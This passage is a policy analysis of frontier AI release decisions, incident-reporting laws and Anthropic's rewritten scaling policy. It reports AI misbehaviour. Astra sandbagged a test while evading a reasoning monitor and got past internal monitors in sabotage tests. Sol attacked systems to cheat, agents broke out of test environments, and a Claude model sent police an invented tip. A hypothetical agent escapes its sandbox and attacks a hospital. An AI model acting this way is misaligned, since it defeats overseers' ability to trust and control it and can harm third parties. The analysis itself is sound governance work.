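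Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve it only when the company's case depends heavily on the risks other developers are already creating. Unlike OpenAI's framework, Anthropic's policy has no clause allowing the board to reverse a release, although a company's board can usually overrule its executives.

OpenAI's test is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, while Anthropic's is whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. Anthropic could therefore accept a larger risk for a larger benefit, and it promises to explain its reasoning when it does.

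Employees at both companies provide a further check. At least 200 people at Anthropic receive the full risk report, and OpenAI's staff can ask for a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation. An executive would therefore find it hard to ignore a clear warning without others in the company knowing.

### The choices

A company with a finished model has five main options:

- **Full release.** Everyone gets the model with ordinary safeguards. Anthropic did this with its upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024.
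- **Release with some abilities withheld.** Anyone can use the model, but its training or the filters around it block certain kinds of work.
- **Access for vetted users only.** Anthropic chose this for Mythos in April 2026. Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* describes Project Glasswing, through which Apple, Nvidia and other partners used the model to strengthen their own software against attack.
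- **Delay.** The company waits until its safeguards are ready.
- **No release.** The company shelves the model. Outsiders may never hear about this, because a company need not announce a model that it has abandoned.

Companies often combine release, restriction and delay. OpenAI delayed Astra, then released it to the public without its strongest cyber functions, which it let a small group of testers use.

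### Astra, from first warning to release

The table compares OpenAI's main steps in 2026 with its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which was still in force.

| Date | What OpenAI did | What the framework provided |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability, and paused Astra work that did not meet new security controls | Begin work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold; halt development of a Critical model until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
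| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, with its largest planned run still on hold | Have adequate safeguards during development |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run | Have adequate safeguards during development |
| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra was Critical, and judged its safeguards sufficient for release | Judge the threshold on all the evidence; assess the safeguards before release |
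| 3 September | Released Astra and published its system card | Publish test results, safeguards and the reasons for release |

OpenAI responded quickly to the first warning. It reached its conclusion on the evening of 6 August, after a few days of tests, and told the public the next day. The framework required it to begin work on safeguards at this stage but did not require a public announcement.

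### Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt

OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls. On 18 August, it reported that some of Astra's training and testing already met them. Safety and alignment work was to resume first.

Whether this broke OpenAI's promise depends on how the rule is read. The company had promised to halt development of a Critical model "until we have specified" safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In its defence, OpenAI had not yet concluded that Astra was Critical. It could also argue that its new controls were that standard, so work that met them could continue.

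A stricter reader could reply that the framework set no standard for models at the Critical level. Its appendix gives examples of safeguards for models at the High level, one step below, and OpenAI was still developing its requirements for more dangerous models in August. On this reading, OpenAI should have stopped everything until it had finished those requirements.

The defence is stronger for early August, when OpenAI had only preliminary results. When it restarted the large run for future versions of Astra on 28 August, it was four days from announcing that the model was Critical. OpenAI said the new requirements were in place by then, but it had described them only in general terms, so outsiders could not check whether the run met them.

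The Hugging Face break-in, rather than the framework, seems to have been the main cause of the two-week pause. *Path to Astra* explains that OpenAI paused this training after the incident to make its training systems more secure. The threshold more clearly explains why OpenAI paused other work on Astra from 7 August. OpenAI cited both the incident and Astra's abilities as reasons for its more general slowdown.

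In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. Astra reached that level before the update was made, and on 18 August OpenAI was still promising a revision. This was not clearly a broken promise, since "expect" is weaker than "will", but it left the company deciding how to handle a Critical model when it already had one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 version, had pointed out that the company had not yet worked out its response to Critical abilities, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

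### Whether Astra was really Critical

One way for a model to reach the Critical cyber level is to exploit unknown flaws in "many" hardened critical systems without human help. OpenAI's strongest evidence came from tests in which its experts supervised Astra but were not allowed to give it ideas. According to the system card, Astra developed a working attack on a widely used browser in 29 hours. The experts then found that the copy OpenAI had provided lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. In a separate test, it went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

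Irregular, the outside company that also tests Anthropic's models, reported less conclusive results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges, which involved finding and exploiting flaws in real products, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI could have used Irregular's results to argue that two successful attacks in its own laboratory did not amount to "many" critical systems. Its choice of the stricter label suggests that it was not simply looking for reasons to launch. But the label also hindered OpenAI less than it might have, because the company announced it together with its finding that the safeguards were good enough, and released the model two days later.

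### Whether the safeguards were sufficient

OpenAI identified two ways Astra could cause serious cyber harm. A malicious user could direct it to carry out an attack, or the model could take harmful actions that nobody had authorised.

OpenAI dealt with the first danger partly by restricting access. Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber functions. OpenAI planned to give them later to vetted defenders with Daybreak Blue access. It expected the safeguards to hinder more legitimate work at launch than it wanted them to in the long run.

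Restricting cyber functions does much less to reduce the second danger, that a model exceeds its instructions, because this can also happen when the user is honest. Against this danger, OpenAI relied on training Astra to behave well and on monitoring it, but the evidence on both was mixed.

Astra behaved better than Sol in some of OpenAI's tests. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test behind the Hugging Face break-in, and added systems that a model could attack to cheat. Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests and Astra in none. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

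But Astra was much better than Sol at hiding what it was doing. In one experiment, OpenAI told both models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge without being caught. A monitor that read their reasoning detected nearly all of the questions Sol deliberately got wrong, but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to hide its abilities this way.

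UK AISI also found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. The institute had limited time and did not complete its tests of how well monitors work when Astra uses tools to carry out tasks. Those results would have been directly relevant to the decision, but the framework did not require OpenAI to wait for them.

OpenAI had anticipated this kind of problem. If a High or Critical model can undermine its safeguards, a "potential response" listed in the framework is to require a safety argument that holds up despite that ability. OpenAI could point out that Astra evaded monitors mainly when testers told it to. When testers told Astra to attack the systems added to ExploitGym, a monitor that could see both its actions and its reasoning caught every successful attack. But Astra got past OpenAI's internal monitors in some other sabotage tests.

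The case for release therefore depended heavily on Astra's good behaviour in tests, which is weaker evidence if the model can tell that it is being tested. In the simulated coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 8.83% of cases, compared with 0.75% in the original work on which OpenAI based the simulation. Readers needed to know at launch that finding no failures in these tests does not show that the model will be reliable elsewhere, but OpenAI amended the system card to emphasise this only six days later.

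OpenAI's decision was defensible because it had strengthened its safeguards and had little evidence that Astra would evade monitoring of its own accord. But a more cautious company with the same evidence could have waited for UK AISI to finish.

### Fable and Mythos

Anthropic's restrictions were much tighter at first. In April 2026 it judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient for a public release of Mythos and gave the model to only a handful of organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Less than three months later it released the first pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It then released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 under the same arrangement, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported on 1 September.

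The latest pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, followed on 9 November. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic describes them as the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

OpenAI has a similar arrangement for Astra, except that it gives approved accounts wider access to a single product, whereas Anthropic gives the two forms separate names. In both cases the public version still has the dangerous abilities, and the company relies on safeguards to keep ordinary users from using them. Anyone who gets past those safeguards may get much of what vetted customers have.

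Unlike OpenAI's framework, Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, so if the company had released Mythos 5.2 to everyone without cyber safeguards, it would have been hard to show that it had broken a specific rule. Anthropic does promise to keep strong filters in place for biological and chemical weapons, and it explicitly allows exemptions for trusted users.

Restricted access has a clear advantage in cybersecurity because defenders who get a powerful model first can repair flaws before attackers find them. It also lets biologists do legitimate work that Fable's filters block. But the company has to decide whom to trust, and a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains widely used software may need the model as much as Apple does but find it harder to get approval.

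Vetting is also difficult to test. OpenAI's framework suggests several ways to check that a model resists misuse, including expert attacks and public bounties. It suggests only one way to check that approved users will not cause severe harm, which is to expand access gradually and watch for abuse. The company may therefore discover a mistake only after it has given the wrong person access.

Companies are likely to prefer restricting a model to delaying it, because they can keep selling a restricted model. That revenue makes a promise to restrict easier to keep, but it could also tempt companies to choose restriction when the real problem is the model's own behaviour. Vetting customers does not fix that problem, since a model working for a vetted bank could still attack the wrong system.

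### How willing the companies are to delay

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, suggested that OpenAI's decision might be the first time a leading lab had slowed down because of what its own AI could do. Anthropic had already kept Mythos from the public in April while letting its partners use it, so whether OpenAI was first depends on whether a restricted release counts as slowing down.

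Delaying Astra set OpenAI back. The company said that securing its research systems had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and Anthropic had a new model on sale two days before Astra came out. But outsiders cannot tell how long the delay was, because OpenAI's announcements did not give the original launch date. Astra was released only 27 days after the first public warning.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, saw the pause as a positive sign, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). She argued that labs should give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards rather than delay for a fixed period. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, also thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort, and said more of its researchers would have left without a pause. He expected future delays to depend on market pressure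 and on how hard it is for companies to verify that their models are aligned. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public, which adds to the market pressure.

Anthropic, by contrast, said on 14 August that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Anthropic may have been just as careful as OpenAI, which had just discovered that its agents could break out of their test environment. A company with better safeguards would have less to fix. METR later agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models had been low in July. Anthropic's promise to delay applies only in limited circumstances that depend on its rivals, although it says it would strongly consider pausing in others.

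These cases are good evidence that a company will delay a release by a few weeks to solve problems that its engineers know how to fix, such as a weak sandbox or a missing monitor. They are much weaker evidence of what it will do about problems with no quick solution. Astra, for example, could hide its reasoning better than earlier models, and OpenAI did not know how to reverse this. OpenAI released the model the same day it disclosed the problem in its *Safety overview* (2026), saying that it took the trend seriously and would keep investigating.

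### The company as judge in its own case

OpenAI set the threshold for Astra, ran many of the tests, and developed the detailed safeguards after seeing what the model could do. It then decided they were sufficient. Its advisers on the decision owed their positions to the leaders who made it. Even if everyone involved was honest, they had strong reasons to interpret doubtful evidence in favour of a launch.

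In OpenAI's defense, it gave Astra a stricter label than it had to, paid outsiders to attack its safeguards, and published findings that made its own monitoring look weak. Its staff also knew far more about the model than anyone else, so a less informed body might have taken longer to decide without making a better decision.

Knowing the most about a model is a reason for a company to present the evidence, but not necessarily to decide alone what to do about it. The public received a summary of the Safeguards Report on the day of the release, when it was too late to object. OpenAI says in the system card that the full report informed both the advisory group's recommendation and the leaders' decision. The framework does not require OpenAI to publish that recommendation or any dissent, so the public might never find out if the chief executive overruled the group.

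OpenAI could fix much of this without giving outsiders a veto. It could publish its standard for Critical safeguards before it tests the next model against that standard, and have the board's safety committee approve any Critical model before its release. It could also publish the advisory group's recommendation with each system card, along with the number of members who disagreed.

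## Monitoring, incident reports and fixes after release

Companies learn much about a model only after release, when far more people use it than any test could include and a few try to do harm with it. Companies promise to watch for misuse, ban those responsible, repair their safeguards and tell others what happened. They do most of this voluntarily. California has required developers to report the most serious incidents since January 2026, and New York will do so from January 2027. But both states define these incidents so narrowly that most of the misuse that companies have disclosed would not qualify.

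### What companies promise

OpenAI outlines its internal plan for safety incidents in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. Staff may learn of an incident through automated monitoring, colleagues, users, regulators or the press. They judge how severe it is, alert the relevant teams, contain the damage and look for the cause. They also work out whether a law or a voluntary commitment requires them to tell anyone outside the company. The framework sets no time limits of its own for these steps, and OpenAI says only that it "may" write a retrospective on what went wrong "if needed".

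A released model can also become more dangerous without retraining if someone connects it to better tools. California requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified version" of a model, but each company decides what counts as substantial and explains its approach in its framework. A company that let an existing model control a web browser could decide the change was not substantial and publish no new report. Anthropic's regular risk reports are a better safeguard against this, because they cover all its public models whether or not anyone thinks a model has changed. In May 2026, Anthropic also revised its rules for updating its assessment of a single model between reports.

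### Two influence operations that OpenAI exposed

OpenAI thinks monitoring works better against influence operations than pre-release testing does, so its record of catching them matters. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had banned two groups of accounts, one from Russia and one from Iran.

OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, so the Russian operators used VPNs to disguise their location. They wrote some fake material with ChatGPT but mostly used it to write reports about their work to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). This meant they were describing their operation to a company that monitors its users. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said this shortcut "helped get them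 caught", according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

The operators' reports described a think tank in Latin America called the Social Research Center, which they appear to have run through an invented person named Mia Clark. Its local researchers apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The operators also used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the false claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026).

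The operators claimed that in May 2026 they posed as an education authority in Lima and emailed schools, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera. Bandera was a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Polish news report about one such event led a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament to suggest barring Bandera's supporters from entering the country. Because a politician had responded, OpenAI put the operation in Category 5 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. It was the first operation at that level that OpenAI had disrupted.

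Outsiders could confirm the last part of this story because a Peruvian outlet, Extra, had reported that a school held the event, and the Polish report was public. But the event alone does not prove that the fake email caused it, and OpenAI warned that the operators took credit for things they had not done. The evidence connecting the school to Russia includes ChatGPT conversations that the public cannot read. Neither NPR nor Antoniuk says when OpenAI first noticed the accounts or when it banned them, so outsiders cannot judge from the press coverage how quickly it acted.

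Journalists could check more of the Iranian case. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under seven fake names but did not name the publications. NPR named two, Daily Kos and Middle East Monitor. NBC News counted at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors in Middle East Monitor, which has since taken down their author pages. The articles that OpenAI found date from July 2025 to October 2026, so the operation had been placing articles for more than a year before the public heard of it. The operators may not have used ChatGPT for all of that time.

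Independent checks were also useful in an earlier case. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reported in August that Russian accounts had been promoting the International Burke Institute, which calls itself an "expert community" based in Israel. Fortune (2026) searched a web archive and found that the institute had published nothing on its site before October 2025. The institute had also listed experts without their agreement, including some from the Council on Foreign Relations, which published *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*. The institute rejected the accusation and said that citations of its work by others did not prove coordination. The checks cast doubt on the institute's credentials but could not establish who controlled the ChatGPT accounts.

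OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, but nobody outside the company can tell what share of the operations on its service it has caught.

### What counts as a reportable incident

OpenAI could choose when to publish these cases and what to include. If an incident is serious enough, the law sets a deadline for reporting it and names the official body that must receive the report.

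California and New York use the same definition of a "critical safety incident", as the texts of State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's RAISE Act show. It covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, results in actual harm;
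- loss of control of a model causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The last item excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it.

The October influence operations fit none of these. The theft of a model's weights fits only if somebody is hurt as a result. This is a serious gap, because the best time to warn the authorities about a stolen model is before anyone has used it.

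The EU's rules cover more. Companies that sign the code of practice must report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights, even if nobody is hurt. They must also report serious harm to health, property or the environment, and violations of fundamental rights. The reporting deadlines are in the safety chapter, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues drafted for the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

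| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Determining that an incident has occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe so | Becoming aware of the model's involvement, including a reasonable suspicion |
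| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 days for a death; 15 days for other serious harm |

Both states also require a developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. In New York, the developer must still file the ordinary report within 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

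When a reporting deadline starts can matter as much as how many days it allows. A company in California might argue that it had not "discovered" a critical safety incident until it finished investigating. New York's law makes that argument harder because the deadline starts once the company has learned enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. The EU code goes further and covers reasonable suspicion, according to ALLAI (2025).

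OpenAI's framework describes gathering information from its investigation and repairs before reporting an incident. That could work within California's 15-day deadline, but a company with two or three days will often have to report before it knows the cause. Both states allow the company to amend its report later. The European Commission has said that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, although act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* cautions that it is not yet clear whether this will hold in practice.

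### One incident under three sets of rules

Suppose a company offers a frontier model in California, New York and the EU. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, a German hospital group reports that an attack from the company's servers has permanently destroyed some of the group's systems. By noon, the company's staff have confirmed that one of their AI agents escaped its sandbox and carried out the attack. At 3 p.m. on Wednesday, they learn that the attack injured two patients and that others are still in danger.

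| Deadline | What the company must do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 3 March, noon at the latest | Report to the EU's AI Office | Two days after confirming that its model disrupted critical infrastructure |
| Thursday 4 March, 3 p.m. | Tell an appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours after discovering an imminent danger to patients |
| Saturday 6 March, 3 p.m. | Report to New York's new office | 72 hours after learning of injuries caused by a loss of control |
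| Thursday 18 March | Report to California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovering the same thing |

The EU report could be due as early as 9 a.m. on Wednesday if the hospital's first message gave the company reasonable grounds for suspicion. Either way, it is due before the company knows that anyone has been hurt. The state reporting periods start only on Wednesday afternoon, when the company first has an injury to report. Neither state defines "loss of control", so the company's lawyers might also dispute whether the term applies.

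If nobody had been injured, the company probably would not have had to report to either state. It would have had to report only if the damage exceeded $1 billion or the agent had deceived its developer in the way the law describes. California said the Hugging Face break-in also fell below its reporting threshold.

If a criminal used the model to attack the hospital, supervised every step and caused ten deaths, the company would probably not have to report the attack to either state, although it would have to report it to the AI Office. The company would not have lost control of the model, and the states' definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks only if they lack meaningful human oversight. Ten deaths are also too few to count as a catastrophe under that definition.

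### What the authorities have published

Outsiders do not know how many incidents companies have reported to California. The state has a portal where developers and members of the public can file reports confidentially. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to the portal but gives no count, and no other authority seems to have published one.

California's first public summary is due in January 2027, and New York's in January 2028. Both will combine and anonymise the reports, and both states exempt the originals from public-records requests. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a detailed report could reveal an unrepaired weakness. But readers will not be able to tell which companies filed reports or whether they filed them on time.

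Large developers must also send each state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential too.

California and New York can each let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead of the state's own if the federal rule is at least about as strict. New York would still receive a copy of every report, but California's law does not require developers to send one.

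### Channels between companies and governments

A single company often sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) noted in February that people who misuse its models may use different companies' models at different stages. OpenAI's earlier *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described a probable Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models. OpenAI could see the prompts but not necessarily the videos, while the company that made the video model might have seen nothing suspicious in a single request.

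Companies can reduce this problem by sharing what they know. The members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed in 2025 to exchange information about threats, weaknesses in safeguards and worrying new abilities. Confidentiality makes companies more willing to share, but it also prevents outsiders from seeing whether a warning from one member led another to act.

GOLD EAGLE is the White House's clearinghouse for software flaws. If a model finds a flaw in hospital software, the clearinghouse could help get it fixed before attackers exploit it. It was not designed for warnings about propaganda or a suspicious biology customer, and companies still mostly decide for themselves whom to tell about those. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI shared information on both October cases with "the relevant authorities".

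### Protection for employees who raise concerns

Employees may be the only people who know that a company has missed a deadline or ignored a warning. California's SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, their superiors or a colleague with authority to investigate. To be protected, they need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk.

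An employee who sues over retaliation has to show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and give anyone who uses it a monthly update on the investigation. They must show the reports to their officers and directors every quarter, but need not show a report to anyone it accuses.

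These protections are strong, but they cover few people. An engineer on an unrelated product who notices that a monitor is switched off may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The special protections also do not cover telling a journalist or an outside evaluator. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

Companies can offer more than the law requires. In March 2026, Anthropic updated its policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy to add reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally about a possible breach. The informal route may be particularly useful for employees who are unsure whether a rule applies and might hesitate to make a formal accusation.

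### How misuse escapes notice

People whose accounts are banned can open new ones. OpenAI acknowledged in October 2025 that the probably Russian operation that made videos was a repeat offender. A careful group can also split its work among many accounts so that none looks suspicious by itself. Investigators therefore look for links between accounts and ban the linked accounts together, as OpenAI did in October 2026. They are less likely to catch people who, unlike those behind the videos, do not write about their plans in the chat.

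Operators can also switch to open-weight models, so better monitoring at OpenAI or Anthropic may push the most careful operators towards models that nobody monitors. The bans still make their work harder if the open-weight models are less capable.

Privacy rules limit how much past activity investigators can see. By April 2026, Anthropic had completed an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards, and two months later it made 30-day retention a condition of using Fable 5. But 30 days is short compared with the Iranian operation. A company that deleted everything after 30 days and first noticed such an operation in its fifteenth month would have lost most of the evidence of how it began. Longer retention would help investigators, but a break-in to the company's systems would then expose the private conversations of many innocent users.

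Sometimes outsiders discover the misuse. Bot Mutiny summarises a case in which an attacker used Claude agents against South Korean banks. Researchers found records of the attacker's Claude sessions only because the attacker had carelessly left them in folders open to the internet.

Victims may also be the first to notice an incident, as Hugging Face was in July 2026, or hear about it long afterwards. On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide during a test. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". SB 53 and the RAISE Act would not necessarily have helped, because they require companies to report critical safety incidents to officials but not to victims.

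## When a company rewrites its commitments

A company that no longer wants to keep a safety promise can often change it. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0, removing what many readers had taken as a promise to stop development, alone if necessary, whenever it could not make its models safe enough.

### Who can change a framework, and with what notice

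At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no veto. Version 2.2 of the policy required Anthropic to publish the new text before any changes took effect, but version 3.0 allows it to publish the text on the day they take effect.

Anthropic announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on the day it took effect. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had pushed for it inside the company for about a year. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) mentions private feedback on early drafts, but the public had no chance to comment.

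OpenAI may give readers even less warning. It has 30 days after updating its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain the change, so the new rules may already apply when the explanation appears. California law sets the same deadline, but it may not cover Anthropic's best-known policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, that Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties.

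### Comparing two versions

Anthropic usually publishes a redline, a copy with the changes marked, which makes versions easy to compare. It offers redlines for version 2.2 and for every version after 3.0, but not for 3.0. In the changelog, Anthropic calls 3.0 a "comprehensive rewrite" and refers readers to a blog post, so readers have to search for what happened to a particular duty themselves.

The most reliable way to compare the two versions is to list every duty in the old one, including those in footnotes and appendices, and find its counterpart in the new one. The reader can then mark each duty as kept, strengthened, weakened, turned into a recommendation, or dropped. If the wording has changed a lot, it helps to imagine something that would have broken the old policy and ask whether it would also break the new one.

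The table does this for the main duties in versions 2.2 and 3.0.

| Duty | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for models that may help people make known weapons | Required | Anthropic will maintain or improve them | Kept, but only for chemical and biological weapons |
| Outside check of whether Anthropic followed its procedures | About once a year | About once a year | Kept |
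| Public account of risks | Summaries of internal reports when it releases a model | A risk report every three to six months on all public models and some internal ones | Strengthened |
| Staff reports of possible breaches | Anonymous channel to the Responsible Scaling Officer | Choice of recipients, and quarterly updates to the board | Strengthened |
| Telling the board and the Trust about a release decision | Before going ahead | Promptly after executives approve the risk report | Weakened |
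| Security against state hackers for models that dramatically speed up AI research | Required | Recommended for all developers | Moved to a recommendation |
| A case that risks from a model's own aims are acceptable, once it can replace an entry-level researcher | Required | Recommended for all developers, with a different trigger | Moved to a recommendation |
| Pausing training if security is inadequate | Required | Delay required only in two situations that depend on rivals | Dropped as a general duty |
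| Withdrawing a model or deleting its weights if nothing else reduces the risk enough | Required | No equivalent | Dropped |
| Telling the US government when a model needs stronger protection | Required | No equivalent | Dropped |
| Preparing for emergencies, including a pause in training | Procedures and exercises | No equivalent | Dropped |
| Assessing models' ability to carry out cyberattacks | Continuing assessment, with no fixed threshold | No equivalent | Dropped |

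A company may continue a practice after it drops its commitment to it. Anthropic still tests its models' cyber abilities, for example, but could now stop without breaking its policy. Williams and Freund found no explanation for why cyber operations were removed from the policy, and suggest that Anthropic may now think such operations are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

### Recommendations and goals in place of requirements

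Version 2.2 combined what Anthropic would do with what it thought would make advanced AI safe. Version 3.0 separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to carry out its plans whatever other companies do, but says it "cannot commit" to following the recommendations on its own.

Anthropic's recommendations for the industry differ most from its own commitments on models that could automate AI research. It recommends that every developer of such a model make a strong argument that even attackers backed by leading states could not use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. It thinks this would probably require security at about level 4 on RAND's five-level scale. Anthropic itself promises to do ambitious security research, keep central logs of all critical development work, and systematically test its models' behaviour. It could complete all of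 these substantial plans and still be unable to keep out a state's hackers.

Anthropic sets out its more detailed goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. It says it will grade itself on these public goals, but that they are "not hard commitments". It can change them, but promises to try not to make a goal easier simply because it is failing to meet it.

Anthropic has met several of these goals. By April 2026, it had launched its planned security research projects, although starting a project is a fairly easy goal. A harder one was to find ways round its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounties combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company achieved this on 6 October, almost three months early. The company compared an automated system with bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers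 between April and September. This work is useful and had a clear deadline, but Anthropic both set the goal and judged the result.

The main new duty is to write risk reports, in which Anthropic has to admit when a model poses a significant risk, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. Williams and Freund consider the reports a real improvement, especially because they also cover some models that only Anthropic's staff use.

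### The promise to pause

In version 2.2, Anthropic called its policy "a public commitment" not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had adequate safeguards. The policy's most explicit rule on pausing concerned a security level Anthropic had already adopted in May 2025. For more dangerous models, the policy required protection against state hackers, but Anthropic had not yet worked out the details. Readers could reasonably infer that Anthropic would stop if it could not provide that protection.

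In a footnote, Anthropic wrote that it "might decide to lower" its own requirements if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. According to Williams and Freund, the first version of the policy had a much narrower exception for an "extreme emergency", and Anthropic widened it in the second.

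Karnofsky acknowledges that people easily got the impression that Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic is responsible for this. A critic who commented on his post said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and he regarded the rewrite as a broken promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also wrote that the change broke promises that many people had relied on for important decisions.

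The footnote means Anthropic never made an unconditional promise. But a company is also responsible for what its staff tell people about its policy, and few readers would expect a footnote to undo the main commitment.

Version 3.0 contains three promises that depend on competitors. The first two apply only to models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research.

- If Anthropic clearly has the lead, it will delay such a model until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained.
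- If all its close competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay.

Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are all about to finish models of this kind, and one rival is careless. Anthropic has no duty to delay, because it does not clearly have the lead and not all its competitors are careful. This is also the situation in which a delay would hurt Anthropic most.

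Under version 2.2, Anthropic might also have gone ahead in this case, but only by using that version's exception. Under version 3.0 it needs no exception, though the board and the Trust would still have to approve its risk report if its justification depended heavily on its rivals' risks.

### Later revisions in 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July, and version 3.4 was still current in early December.

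- **Version 3.1 (2 April)** clarified how Anthropic measures the pace of AI progress and stated that it could pause even when the policy did not require it.
- **Version 3.2 (29 April)** gave the Trust its powers over external review.
- **Version 3.3 (26 May)** revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons and the rules for updates on individual models.
- **Version 3.4 (8 July)** revised the AI-research threshold again and reduced the number of employees who must receive the full risk report, from all staff with ordinary clearance to at least 200.

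A company can weaken a duty without changing its wording by changing the threshold that triggers it. In version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, a model crossed the threshold for new weapons if it could "significantly help" groups such as expert-backed teams. Since version 3.3, a model crosses it only if it can replace scarce human expertise, which is harder. But the new threshold also includes weapons that could do about as much damage as COVID-19, while the earlier one covered only weapons that could do far more. Anthropic says the new wording fits the threat better, and it may be right, but a model that helped experts a great deal without replacing any of them could have crossed the old threshold and not the new one.

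### Competitor clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

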